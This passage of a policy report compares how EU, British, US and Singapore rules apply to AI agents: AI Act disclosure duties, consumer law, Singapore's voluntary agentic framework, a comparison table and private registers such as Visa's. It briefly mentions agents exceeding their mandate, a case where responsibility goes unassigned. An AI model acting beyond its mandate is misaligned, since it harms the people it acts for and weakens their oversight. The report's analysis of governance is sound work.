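The European Union has binding rules, but it did not write them mainly for agents. Article 50(1) of its AI Act requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent's ID could help with this. But Article 50(1) does not require an agent to identify itself to another agent or to name its owner. The Act also provides for an EU database of many high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's credit. The database lists products rather than running copies, and it would not normally include an ordinary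 shopping agent. *AI Identity* adds that the Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate.

EU consumer law bans misleading and aggressive sales practices whether a person or software carries them out. Sellers that use automated decisions to personalise a price must also tell consumers so. In spring 2026, EU regulators set out how existing laws may apply to agents, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* (2026).

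Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data, make named people accountable for the agent, test and monitor it, and prepare users to supervise it. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain answerable under Singapore's ordinary laws.

| Place | Binding rules that can apply to agents | Guidance specific to agents |
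|---|---|---|
| United States | General consumer, contract and tort law; some state AI laws | NIST's voluntary standards work |
| Britain | Consumer, data protection and financial services law | CMA guidance; the regulators' joint statement; the financial regulator's expectations |
| European Union | AI Act, consumer law and product liability law | Regulators' explanations of existing law |
| Singapore | General law | Model framework for agents |

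None of these measures creates a public register of running agents. Private rules, such as Visa's registration requirement, may produce a register first. Although no legislature has voted on such rules, a shop that depends on card payments may find them as hard to ignore as a law.
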